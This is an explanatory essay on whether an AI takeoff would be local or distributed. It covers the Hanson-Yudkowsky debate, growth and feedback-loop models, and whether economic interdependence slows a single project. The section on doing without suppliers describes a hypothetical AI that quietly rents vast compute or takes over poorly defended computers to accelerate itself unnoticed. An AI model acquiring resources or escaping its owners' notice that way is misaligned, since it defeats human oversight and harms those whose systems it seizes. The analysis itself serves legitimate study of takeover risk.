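# Local or distributed AI takeoff, and whether economic interdependence slows it

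## What local and distributed takeoff mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which AI sharply speeds up economic growth. Researchers disagree about how long it would last and, separately, about where it would happen. In a local takeoff, one project that starts with a small share of the world's resources outgrows everyone else. In a distributed takeoff, which some authors call global, many firms, sectors and countries advance together and no project outgrows the rest. Much of the dispute is about interdependence, which means that each part of an economy relies on the others for inputs, ideas and customers. A laboratory that needs the world's chips, electricity and paying customers may find it hard to outgrow the rest of the world, but the same ties may also help everyone advance faster.

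The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The debate over whether this would happen in one place or many came later. In *Dreams of Autarky*, the economist Robin Hanson (1999) argued that futurists expect too much autarky (self-sufficiency), including in their visions of a "local singularity", in which one small group suddenly grows big enough to take over everything. Hanson posted a first version to a mailing list on 9 September 1999. Eight days later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Dreams of Autarky* that he thought a small laboratory could manage a sudden takeover only if AI had already begun to automate design. The two argued at length on a shared blog in 2008, and those posts fill most of *The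 Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). There, Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%. Whether takeoff is local affects who would hold power and how much notice the rest of the world would get. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that the limits governments, firms and rival countries now place on one another could fail if a single actor became far more capable than the rest. They also warn that packing years of progress into months would leave society less time to steer or adapt.

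### Speed and locality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rough scale for takeoff speed, which appears in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. How local a takeoff is depends on how large a share of the world the first movers control. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011) describes a live debate that year in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs.

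A takeoff's speed doesn't determine whether it is local or distributed, and there are examples of all four combinations. Two come from the past, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses both. Hominids pulled ahead of chimpanzees slowly, over millions of years, but the gains were entirely local because hominid genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. The modern world economy is slow and distributed. When China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, China was catching up on knowledge that other countries had already produced and that it could import cheaply.

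The fast cases are hypothetical. Hanson modelled an economy that runs on software copies of human brains and concluded that the whole global economy might double within months. This takeoff would be distributed and very fast by any historical standard, though only "moderate" on Bostrom's scale. Yudkowsky imagines a fast local takeoff in which a project is seven days ahead of its nearest rival when its self-improvement suddenly speeds up sharply. The seven-day lead becomes a technological advantage large enough for the project to shut its competitors down.

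Speed and locality are still somewhat related. In Yudkowsky's limiting case, a trick yields superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it, and a runner-up is unlikely to find the same trick in those five seconds. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) draw a similar link in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, based on the supply chain. In their account, the more of the economy a takeoff requires, the less sudden and less concentrated it tends to be. If better AI software is enough to drive the takeoff, the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model, and they expect power to concentrate among the owners of the chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If the takeoff also needs better chip designs, each round takes many months, and firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain a share of the power. If it also needs more chip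 factories, each round takes years and power spreads across the industrial base, with China and the Gulf states perhaps heavily involved.

### Capability and output

AI capabilities can climb steeply while economic output barely rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates "narrow" capabilities, which help with improving AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. For AI progress to accelerate, only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into AI research. AI might therefore improve quickly at coding, mathematics and other work whose results are easy to check, while progress elsewhere is held back by data that are slow to collect. The online discussion *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* includes a low-confidence forecast that if a takeoff comes soon, runs on software alone and is not deliberately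 slowed, AI may become very superhuman before world output ever grows at 25% a year.

A claim that economic interdependence slows a takeoff could mean that it slows the growth of capability, the effect of capability on output, or the concentration of both in one place. If hospitals take ten years to adopt a diagnostic system that already works, the delay holds down output. But it doesn't slow research at the laboratory that built the system, unless the laboratory was counting on the hospitals' money. We also can't infer from the delay whether a second laboratory is close behind.

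### Growth rates and doubling times

Writers on takeoff usually state growth as a doubling time, because annual percentages become unwieldy once growth is fast. Something that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Hanson puts the doubling time of the world economy over the past century or so at roughly fifteen years. That is growth of about 4.7% a year, since the fifteenth root of 2 is about 1.047. A doubling every month would multiply the economy by 2¹², or 4,096, in a year.

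For small growth rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years. For 4.7%, the result is the same fifteen years. This shortcut is inaccurate for large rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, an increase of 230%. The shortcut would give a doubling time of under four months, while the full formula gives seven months.

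Growth is exponential if its doubling time stays the same, however long that is. Yudkowsky's example is productivity growth of 0.25% a year, which takes about 280 years to double productivity. In explosive growth, the growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. An economy that doubled every month forever would be growing very fast, but not explosively in this sense.

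### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements when having more of one does little good without more of the other, and substitutes when one can replace the other. Most real pairs lie somewhere between, and economists place them with a number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). The usual formula is the constant-elasticity, or CES, production function. With two inputs X and Z that carry equal weight, output is

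Y = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Start with both inputs at 1, so that output is also 1. Think of X as AI labour and Z as something AI cannot supply, and raise X to 100 while Z stays put. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1), or 1.98. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½, and output is (½ × 10 + ½ × 1)², which comes to 30.25. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1 output approaches the square root of X times Z, here 10. The gap between the cases widens as X grows:

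| σ | Output when X = 100 | Output when X = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 30 | about 250,000 |

When σ is below 1, there is a ceiling, which in this example is 2 however abundant X becomes, because the scarce input Z is a bottleneck. Similarly, a job with two one-hour steps takes 120 minutes. If the first step becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes 60.6 minutes, so it runs 1.98 times as fast, as in the first row of the table. Speeding up the first step further can never bring the job under an hour. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to AI development and conclude that if a system depends on two processes whose computing requirements add together, and AI improves only one of them, progress comes in a spurt and then stalls.

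Much of the argument about interdependence is about σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and other inputs. People who expect human judgment, laboratory experiments or electricity to hold back a takeoff are assuming that these inputs complement AI, with σ well under 1, while those who expect AI to find a way around each of them assume a higher value.

### When a feedback loop explodes

A feedback loop is a chain in which an output returns as an input to its own further improvement. Better AI that helps to build better AI is such a loop, but so is the use of computers to design computers, and that has gone on for decades without an explosion. What separates the cases is how much each advance adds to the next. Write S for the level of AI software and choose units so that the constants drop out:

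dS/dt = S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which S improves. Divide both sides by S and the growth rate is S^(−β), so everything depends on the sign of β, which stands for diminishing returns to research. When β is positive, each advance takes more effort than the last relative to the help that better software gives, and the growth rate falls as S rises. When β is zero the growth rate is constant and S grows exponentially. When β is negative the growth rate climbs with S, and S reaches infinity at a finite date. Starting from S = 1, the three cases run as follows:

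| Time | β = 0.5 | β = 0 | β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

In the last column, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings fits into two units of time.

The β in the equation above can be negative even though ideas in most fields get harder to find, as Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He starts from a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which technology A improves at a rate proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β). Here L is the number of researchers, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. With L fixed and β positive, growth slows. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the efficiency of the software. L is then proportional to A,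 and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. The loop explodes if λ is larger than β, even if ideas keep getting harder to find. With λ at 0.6, growth explodes if β is 0.4 and fades if β is 0.8. The β in the simpler equation is equivalent to β − λ in this model, which is diminishing returns minus the help from AI researchers. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, machines that can design better machines need not produce an explosion if returns diminish quickly enough or a bottleneck weakens the loop.

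Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes growth would actually become infinite. A curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date can still describe a large part of a takeoff well before it stops fitting near some limit. He also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date, for example when the speed of improvement is proportional to A × log A.

His main point is that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time one trip round the loop takes, which he calls the generation time, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Delay slowed the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction took two minutes to double because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late. By Yudkowsky's account, the same multiplication without the late neutrons would have doubled the reaction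 every tenth of a second. For AI software, the comparable delay is, for now, the months a training run takes.

The feedback equation applies to a single laboratory or to the whole world, so it can't be used to determine whether a takeoff is local. If two projects follow the same curve and the follower lags by 0.1 time units, meaning it reaches each level of capability that much later, the leader's percentage advantage depends on β. With β at 0, the leader is always about 11% ahead. With β at 0.5, its advantage shrinks to about 5% by time 1.9. With β at −0.5, it is 21% ahead at time 1 and four times as capable at time 1.9, even though the lag hasn't changed. Ord counts this widening gap among the dangers of rapid self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader and that the leader needs nothing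 from anyone else.

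## The case that growth will be distributed

Hanson is the main defender of the view that a takeoff would be distributed, but he does not expect it to be slow. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his summary of his position. He writes that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition in the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster. He extrapolates from the jumps in the growth rate that came with farming and then industry. He denies only that one small project would make the jump alone and leave everyone else behind.

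A project that starts with a millionth of the world's economic capacity would have to double about twenty more times than the rest of the world to match it, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Hanson's opponents sometimes imagine this taking weeks. If it took three weeks, the project would have to double about once a day, while a world economy that doubles every fifteen years would grow by about 0.3%.

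### The division of labour

In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson observes that a cell makes most of what it needs, and that a human body needs little more than air, water, food and some warmth. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that supplied themselves. Then towns began to specialise and trade, followed by regions and countries. A product now contains parts from distant places, and the gains from specialising far outweigh the cost of transport. Hanson suggests that futurists imagine space colonies, factories and AI systems that are as self-sufficient as a tribe because human minds evolved in small tribes and have not caught up with this change.

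One of Hanson's examples is a refrigerator-sized factory, proposed by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, that could make almost any product, including a copy of itself. By Hanson's figures, manufacturing accounted for about 15% of American output, and the physical capital used in manufacturing for about 5%. Precise control over atoms would directly cheapen only that capital. The rest of manufacturing would stay as expensive as before unless the machine also automated everything else a factory does, such as checking quality, handling waste and recovering from errors.

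Hanson then gives two conditions a technology must meet to let a small group outgrow the world. Progress in the technology must depend only on earlier progress in the same technology, which the group can keep producing at will. That progress must also be enough for the group to take over without advances in anything else. He wrote that no such technology had yet appeared. Computer chips clearly fail the first condition. Each reduction in size is harder than the last, and the industry can keep going because a richer world spends more on the problem. He adds that when regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

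Hanson argues that few people will choose self-sufficiency, not that it is physically impossible. He says small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small connected groups, which remain far ahead. This is a good argument against a project that cuts itself off. But a project could buy chips and electricity, sell some services and keep only its best research secret. It would then benefit from the world's division of labour while sharing little of what it learned. To rule out a local takeoff by such a project, Hanson also has to show that its research would not get far ahead of research elsewhere.

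### Many modules, many small improvements

Hanson took up that question in 2014, after reading *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom expects that whichever project pulls ahead first will gain a decisive lead. Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean average ability across many mental tasks. Brains do these tasks by combining many specialised modules, and software does them by combining code from large libraries. Getting smarter therefore means improving the modules, adding new ones and finding better ways to combine them. A system much better at innovating in every field would need better versions of thousands of modules. Hanson thought this was far more work than a project the size of the Manhattan Project could do.

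Hanson rejected two shortcuts that a project might take. The first was finding a much better architecture, meaning the overall plan of an AI system. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another, and he thought that getting many details right mattered more. The second was specialising in innovation itself. He doubted that anyone could specialise very far in this, because a system that learns better in general has to be better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning.

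He next argues that better software may well make it easier to write better software, but that it does so for everyone who has it. A team that makes an improvement usually sells access to it. The sales pay for the team's next project, and the buyers build on the improvement. A local takeoff therefore needs feedback that is much stronger inside the project than outside. If the earlier project with a millionth of the world's capacity doubles in size every month and nobody else grows, it catches up with the rest of the world in twenty months. If outsiders grow half as fast as the project, catching up takes forty months. If they grow 90% as fast, it takes 200 months, or nearly seventeen years, and by then the whole world has grown enormously.

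A project can try to widen the gap by keeping its improvements secret, but Hanson objects that it then loses the revenue it needs to grow. The lost revenue may be smaller than he suggests, since many companies sell products and services while keeping their source code secret, as Yudkowsky had already pointed out in 2008. Yudkowsky added that secrecy does little for a firm as long as most of the progress it relies on comes from outside.

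Hanson sums up his view with an analogy. Someone in the year 1000 who heard that a powerful thing called "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might picture a blacksmith who creates industry in his workshop and uses it to make the whole town obey him. Industry actually took thousands of inventions and spread across thousands of sites. The analogy illustrates Hanson's position but gives it little independent support, because whether intelligence resembles industry is the point in dispute. Software, for example, is far easier to copy than an ironworks. Hanson himself made an exception for software copies of human brains, because a copy that almost works is of little use, so the first one that does work could bring a sudden gain.

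He gave a longer list of reasons in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes in full. Here Hanson describes a local takeoff as one in which a small team and its AI become better than the rest of the world combined at innovation, theft or some mixture of the two, within days to months. He compares the scenario to the plot of a comic book with a super-villain. Some of his fifteen points repeat the argument about modules and architecture, but others concern research itself:

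- Society may spend too little on research, but not vastly too little. If it did, a small team might find many cheap improvements that everyone else had missed.
- A few geniuses do not produce most research progress, so one brilliant machine should not be expected to replace a whole field.
- Intelligence is not vastly more useful in research than in other work.
- Humans outcompeted other primates mainly by sharing culture, and a modest difference between brains may have been enough to make that possible.

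The last point is Hanson's answer to the hominid example, in which one lineage outpaced its relatives. If sharing culture made the difference, the gains came from connections among many minds. But Hanson also says that culture probably doesn't accumulate below some threshold. This supports his opponents' view that a small improvement in a mind can have sudden and very unequal effects.

Hanson makes the fifteen points in a single paragraph with few references. One reader complained that Hanson is much more emphatic than the works he cites, and Muehlhauser, who ranks Hanson among the best-informed critics of a local takeoff, agreed.

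### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson had already applied the argument to an imaginary company in November 2008, at the start of the blog debate with Yudkowsky that the two later turned into a book. Companies use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes these improvements form a loop in which tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When a loop is short and its links are strong, the whole set can improve very quickly, but usually only for a while. Hanson counts at most three such bursts in history that had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

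His imaginary company, UberTool, believes it has found an unusually good set of such tools. It plans to spend millions using these tools to improve one another, and to keep the main results to itself. It will emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks readers to imagine they are venture capitalists and say what would persuade them that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

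Hanson then gives the real case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, and in 1968 demonstrated them, along with video conferencing, to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart understood the century's most powerful invention earlier and in more detail than almost anyone. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. The tools had apparently not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much, because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

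Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He measured a loop's strength by a number k, which corresponds to the 1.0006 new neutrons per neutron in the Chicago reaction. Suppose a program that speeds up other programs runs on its own code and becomes 20% faster, and each further round yields a fifth of the previous round's gain, so k is 0.2. The total improvement is 20%, then 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. In general, if the first gain is g and k is below 1, the gains add up to g ÷ (1 − k). With k at 0.9, the same first step would eventually add 200%. With k at 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

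Yudkowsky gave two reasons why Engelbart's gains dwindled. First, the computer of the time made it easier to cut and paste text, but it did not help the user with the harder part of writing, which is finding good ideas and sentences. If Engelbart overestimated the effort spent struggling with a typewriter by a factor of ten, a hoped-for gain of 20% was really 2%. Second, the team relied on progress made outside its laboratory. If a team creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making the team 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%.

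A program that can revise how it improves itself may still stop improving, as one of Yudkowsky's own examples shows. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that worked by rules of thumb and could revise them, including the rules for revising rules. It won a championship in a war game without having played a human before. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it eventually stalled. Yudkowsky blamed its lack of the abstract insight that lets people skip most of the bad options.

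Hanson was unconvinced by the explanation of Engelbart's failure. He asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive than they were in 1950, even at designing better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to a mind should count as "recursive", when many inventions have widened the range of things people can improve. Yudkowsky answered that only gains that go into making still better tools matter here, and that most office work contributes nothing to that.

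Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Yudkowsky agreed that a real UberTool would have failed, because technology at the time advanced through the work of thousands or millions of engineers, and no firm could bring all of that work in-house. He thought this limit would not apply to an AI that could do the engineers' work itself. Hanson's case against a local takeoff therefore depends on the outside world continuing to supply most of what a leading project needs, including the many small insights that come from users.

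In the same week, Hanson listed factors that make the best competitor in a field more or less dominant. Large differences in resources make it more dominant, as do designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Information leaks and shared standards make it less dominant. So does interdependence, because when firms buy from one another, some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added other factors, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. Interdependence may spread the gains in this way without slowing anyone down.

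UberTool now has real counterparts. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build AI that improves itself. Another start-up, Discovery Loop, plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs. But it gets its computing power from Google, so it is far from self-sufficient.

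### What large general models change

Hanson formed several of his premises when every AI system did one narrow job. In *Dreams of Autarky*, he guessed that software would collectively be much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single module that could pass the Turing test. As late as September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that the key to intelligence was having many tools that are not fully general, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Since then, single language models have learned to translate, write software, answer medical questions and hold long conversations. His guess about modules was wrong, and a century now looks far too long an estimate for human-level AI.

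This most weakens the claim that a project would have to improve thousands of modules one by one, because a better general model is usually better at many tasks at once. Hanson can still reply that the work inside a training run consists of many small improvements and that other laboratories make similar ones. That would support a distributed takeoff, but the argument would then depend on rivals keeping up rather than on intelligence being too scattered for one project to improve.

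His view that architecture matters little has fared worse. The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, mattered a great deal. But Google researchers published it in 2017, a year after *The Age of Em* came out, which let other laboratories use it too, and Google didn't outgrow the world. That outcome fits his view that growth will be distributed. A big discovery leads to a local takeoff only if its owner can keep it private long enough to use the advantage.

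In the same interview, Hanson discussed how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. If progress is smooth, a team is unlikely to find a single advance that puts it far ahead. He cited records of the best locomotive at each date, which improved fairly steadily, and studies of innovation that find mostly small steps. Citations of academic papers show the same pattern in every field. He admitted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, was a jump, but thought computing had produced jumps of that size for seventy years. AI Impacts also recorded what might change his mind: examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or evidence of important differences in architecture between human and primate brains. The transformer is a reasonable candidate for such an innovation.

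Hanson's economic premises do not depend on how an AI system works internally. A laboratory that serves general models still needs suppliers and paying customers. Its researchers can leave for a rival, and its customers can use its models to improve their own products.

He defended his conclusion in a later essay, putting the chance of the full runaway scenario, in which the AI also becomes an agent and its goals change radically, at much less than 1%. He argued in part that the scenario needs three rare things together: a very lumpy advance, a technology that improves abilities across the board, and a powerful technique that one project keeps secret for a long time. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all three would occur one time in a thousand. One reader objected that the first two tend to go together, since an AI able to improve itself might well produce a sudden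 and broad advance. If they always occurred together, the same figures would give one chance in a hundred.

Although Hanson gave the danger low odds, he proposed liability rules for the risks of AI that rapidly becomes powerful, partly in response to calls for a pause in development (*Foom Liability*, 2023). From mid-September to late October 2026, his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, was mainly about morality and what he calls cultural drift. The only post title about AI from those weeks is "Don't Other AIs".

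### Many systems, perhaps one owner

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues from the design of AI systems that advanced AI is better imagined as a growing collection of services, including the development of new services, than as a single mind that rewrites itself. AI research consists of many tasks, he says, and developers can automate them one after another with specialised tools. As they automate more of these tasks, AI technology helps to improve AI technology faster and faster, though no individual system modifies itself. Drexler later acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide these services and that large language models had shown how one general technology could provide many of them.

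Drexler's loop is distributed across systems, but not necessarily across firms or countries. A single company could own every service in the collection, and Drexler says that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. He also observes that a developer that gathers experience from all its deployed systems can learn much faster than any one of them could, which favours concentration. A maker of self-driving cars, for example, can collect data from millions of miles of driving a day. Drexler thinks that automating research could make AI advance surprisingly quickly, so his account isn't an argument for slow progress.

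In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and they compare its growth to that of a city. They think the picture of one enormous mind raising itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps came from new forms of social organisation. Primate intelligence grew with group size, language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions handle problems that none of their members understood. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without grasping their role in the wider economy.

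Their evidence from AI is what they describe as their own study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The study found that these steps often resemble an argument among several people who question and correct one another. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the models became more accurate on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the pattern more common.

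The finding supports the idea that good reasoning has a social structure. It gives less support to a distributed takeoff, because the whole conversation takes place inside one model. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results. A laboratory with enough chips could run a very large society of such agents in-house, which would give it the internal division of labour that Hanson expected a small project to lack. Copies of one model may have less varied knowledge than the world's people and firms, in which case the laboratory would still gain from dealing with outsiders. But the study compared ways of reasoning inside a model and did not test whether outside knowledge helps.

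Even if growth is distributed, society may not have time to adjust. Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, told Axios that today's political, economic and legal institutions were not designed to absorb AI this quickly.

Evans and colleagues expect people to remain part of the system, and Hanson expects the parts of the world economy to keep growing together. Someone who later debated Hanson questioned how far this pattern extends. It held among humans because people had things to offer one another. Apes did not share in the growth, and many lost their habitat. Horses had a place in the economy while people needed them for transport, and lost it when engines took over the work.

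## The case that one project could outgrow the world

Yudkowsky thinks a single AI project could reach the point where it no longer needs the rest of the world. He expects an AI that improves its own thinking to advance far faster than any economy has. He also expects it to get whatever it still needs from outside too quickly for suppliers to slow it down.

### Removing the fixed layer

Yudkowsky's argument starts with optimizers, his word for processes that search for better designs. The first, natural selection, produced steadily better brains, but its method of random mutation, recombination and selection barely changed during mammalian evolution. *Homo erectus* was cleverer than its ancestors, but that cleverness did almost nothing to guide the next mutations. Human brains became the second optimizer. People invented farming, writing, science and computers, and each invention made later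 ones easier. But nobody could use the gains to enlarge their brain, speed up their neurons or rewrite their methods of thinking.

In both cases, the designs improved while the optimizer barely changed. If an AI can redesign its own algorithms, the optimizer improves too, because whatever makes the AI think better also makes it better at the next redesign.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky uses a bond to illustrate the difference between linear and exponential growth. A man buys a ten-year bond for $10,000, spends the $500 it pays each year, and plans to roll it over forever. After twenty years he has received $10,000 in interest. If he had reinvested every payment in bonds at the same 5%, he would have gained about $16,500, and the gap would keep widening.

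In the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky puts this in general terms. Suppose a fixed optimizer reaches level y = F(t) after working for time t. If the level reached so far now sets the speed of progress, the equation becomes dy/dt = F(y). He calls this folding the curve in on itself. The result depends on the original curve:

| Fixed optimizer | Folded curve | Growth after folding |
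|---|---|---|
| y = √t | dy/dt = √y | Keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer |
| y = t | dy/dt = y | Exponential |
| y = e^t | dy/dt = e^y | Infinite at a finite date |

From this, Yudkowsky concluded in *Hard Takeoff*, a December 2008 post, that a self-improving AI should either peter out or "go FOOM", his term for a sudden, enormous gain in ability. He argued that a gentle takeoff would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. But many laws of diminishing returns produce growth that neither stalls nor explodes, including the one in the first row of the table, which is the β = 0.5 case of the feedback equation discussed earlier.

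A reader made a similar objection, and Yudkowsky replied that his claim was about human timescales. He thought most rates of self-improvement would be too slow for people to notice or too fast for them to react to, just as most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for people. This is a better argument, but it assumes that human timescales have no special influence on the process. Another reader pointed out that people would do all the early work on AI, perhaps for many years, and that even a very intelligent AI would rely on the human economy for parts. So far this reader has been right. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range from people doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it. Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement would either stall or explode applies to a mind that improves without outside help, so it is little guide to the stages when people and AI share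 the work.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asks what a project gains when it uses cognitive work to build better minds. He calls these gains the returns on cognitive reinvestment and outlines three possibilities for k, the strength of this feedback loop.

If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Developers might build AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them would achieve little more than one would, because the easy discoveries would be gone. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, which is roughly the view he attributes to Hanson. If k is well above 1 and each round is quick, the first AI to reach that point gets further and further ahead of the rest.

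When gains are reinvested, quick returns matter more than large ones. An investment that multiplies capability by 1.001 every hour multiplies it by about 6,300 over a year, far more than one that multiplies it by 100 every year. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI to rewrite its code or rent more chips long before it builds a chip factory.

His main evidence that returns are large comes from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so the step from ape to scientist did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware. As far as he can tell from fossils and tools, successive improvements also did not each take ten times as long as the last. The growth of the brain also suggests that better algorithms made extra neurons more valuable. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if additional thinking had been worth little, more efficient wiring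 would have led to smaller brains that did the same work for less food.

Yudkowsky uses two formulas from population genetics to answer the objection that selection for intelligence became much stronger, and that each gain really did require more selection. In a population of N individuals, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(N) ÷ s generations to do so. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance and needs about 2,300 generations. With a 0.1% advantage, it has a 0.2% chance and needs about 23,000 generations, or roughly half a million years. If successive improvements to the brain had brought much smaller benefits, its evolution would have nearly stopped.

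This is reasonable evidence against steeply diminishing returns up to human intelligence, but weaker evidence about returns beyond it. If Hanson is right that shared culture made the difference, much of the human advantage came from language, which a species can acquire only once. Yudkowsky accepts that humans crossed such a threshold, but doubts that such a young species is 99% of the way past it. AI systems could copy a skill directly from one to another, which people still cannot do.

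The jump from chimpanzees to humans is also a doubtful model for AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports an objection by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a more gradual takeoff. Natural selection was not favoring skill with technology in chimpanzees, so large, easy gains could go unused for millions of years. AI companies constantly look for such gains and would probably take them earlier, in smaller steps.

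### One project against billions of people

A project with high returns still starts out much smaller than the world. Yudkowsky thinks the gap is smaller than it looks, because humanity puts very little of its brainpower into improving AI. Most people are not researchers, and most researchers work on other things. They spend years in school, sleep every night, and share ideas through speech and writing, so thousands of people repeat the same thinking. Adding people also helps little with some problems. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move.

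After subtracting all these losses, Yudkowsky suspected in 2013 that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match humanity's effort. At the time, he also believed that better software had always mattered more to AI than better hardware. Leading laboratories have since spent billions of dollars on chips, so his estimate of the cost looks low, though a few companies can evidently afford that much.

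Hanson usually asks why an AI would not face the same obstacles that people do. People cannot all do research, because some have to grow food and generate electricity, so he asks whether an AI would also have to spend most of its time supporting itself. Yudkowsky replies that an AI well ahead of its rivals could cover its expenses with a small part of its computing power. But if many similar AIs compete for the same paid work, the price of that work falls and each AI must devote more of its capacity to earning money. Yudkowsky's answer therefore works only for a project that already has a large lead.

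### Doing without suppliers

Yudkowsky replies to the argument from interdependence that a project can depend on the world at first and still outgrow it. In *Hard Takeoff*, he imagines an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then finds a service it can sell and rents a huge amount of computing power, using half of it to earn the rent. Or it takes over poorly defended computers. If 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five. Every later improvement to its code also runs on all of the new hardware, which may be enough to push k above 1.

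Trade speeds this project up, so its dependence on outsiders does not protect them. The project needs a large stock of chips that it can obtain quickly, software that runs well across all of them, and chip owners who don't notice or don't object. Renting has limits, because seeking a large share of the world's chips will drive up their price and attract attention.

Manufacturing is a harder problem. In *Total Nano Domination*, a post of 27 November 2008 reprinted in his book with Hanson, Yudkowsky argues that Engelbart's team could not have taken over the world even with much better software, because it had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a utility. The team could not improve the chips or make the electricity cheaper, and a group's improvements compound only through the things it does itself. Yudkowsky then considers molecular nanotechnology, machines that build products atom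 by atom. A molecular factory that could make solar cells and copies of itself would get its energy and materials from its surroundings rather than from suppliers.

He doubts that the Soviet Union could have conquered the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because the computer industry relies on a long chain of factories. He thinks a molecular factory with a library of designs might have been enough.

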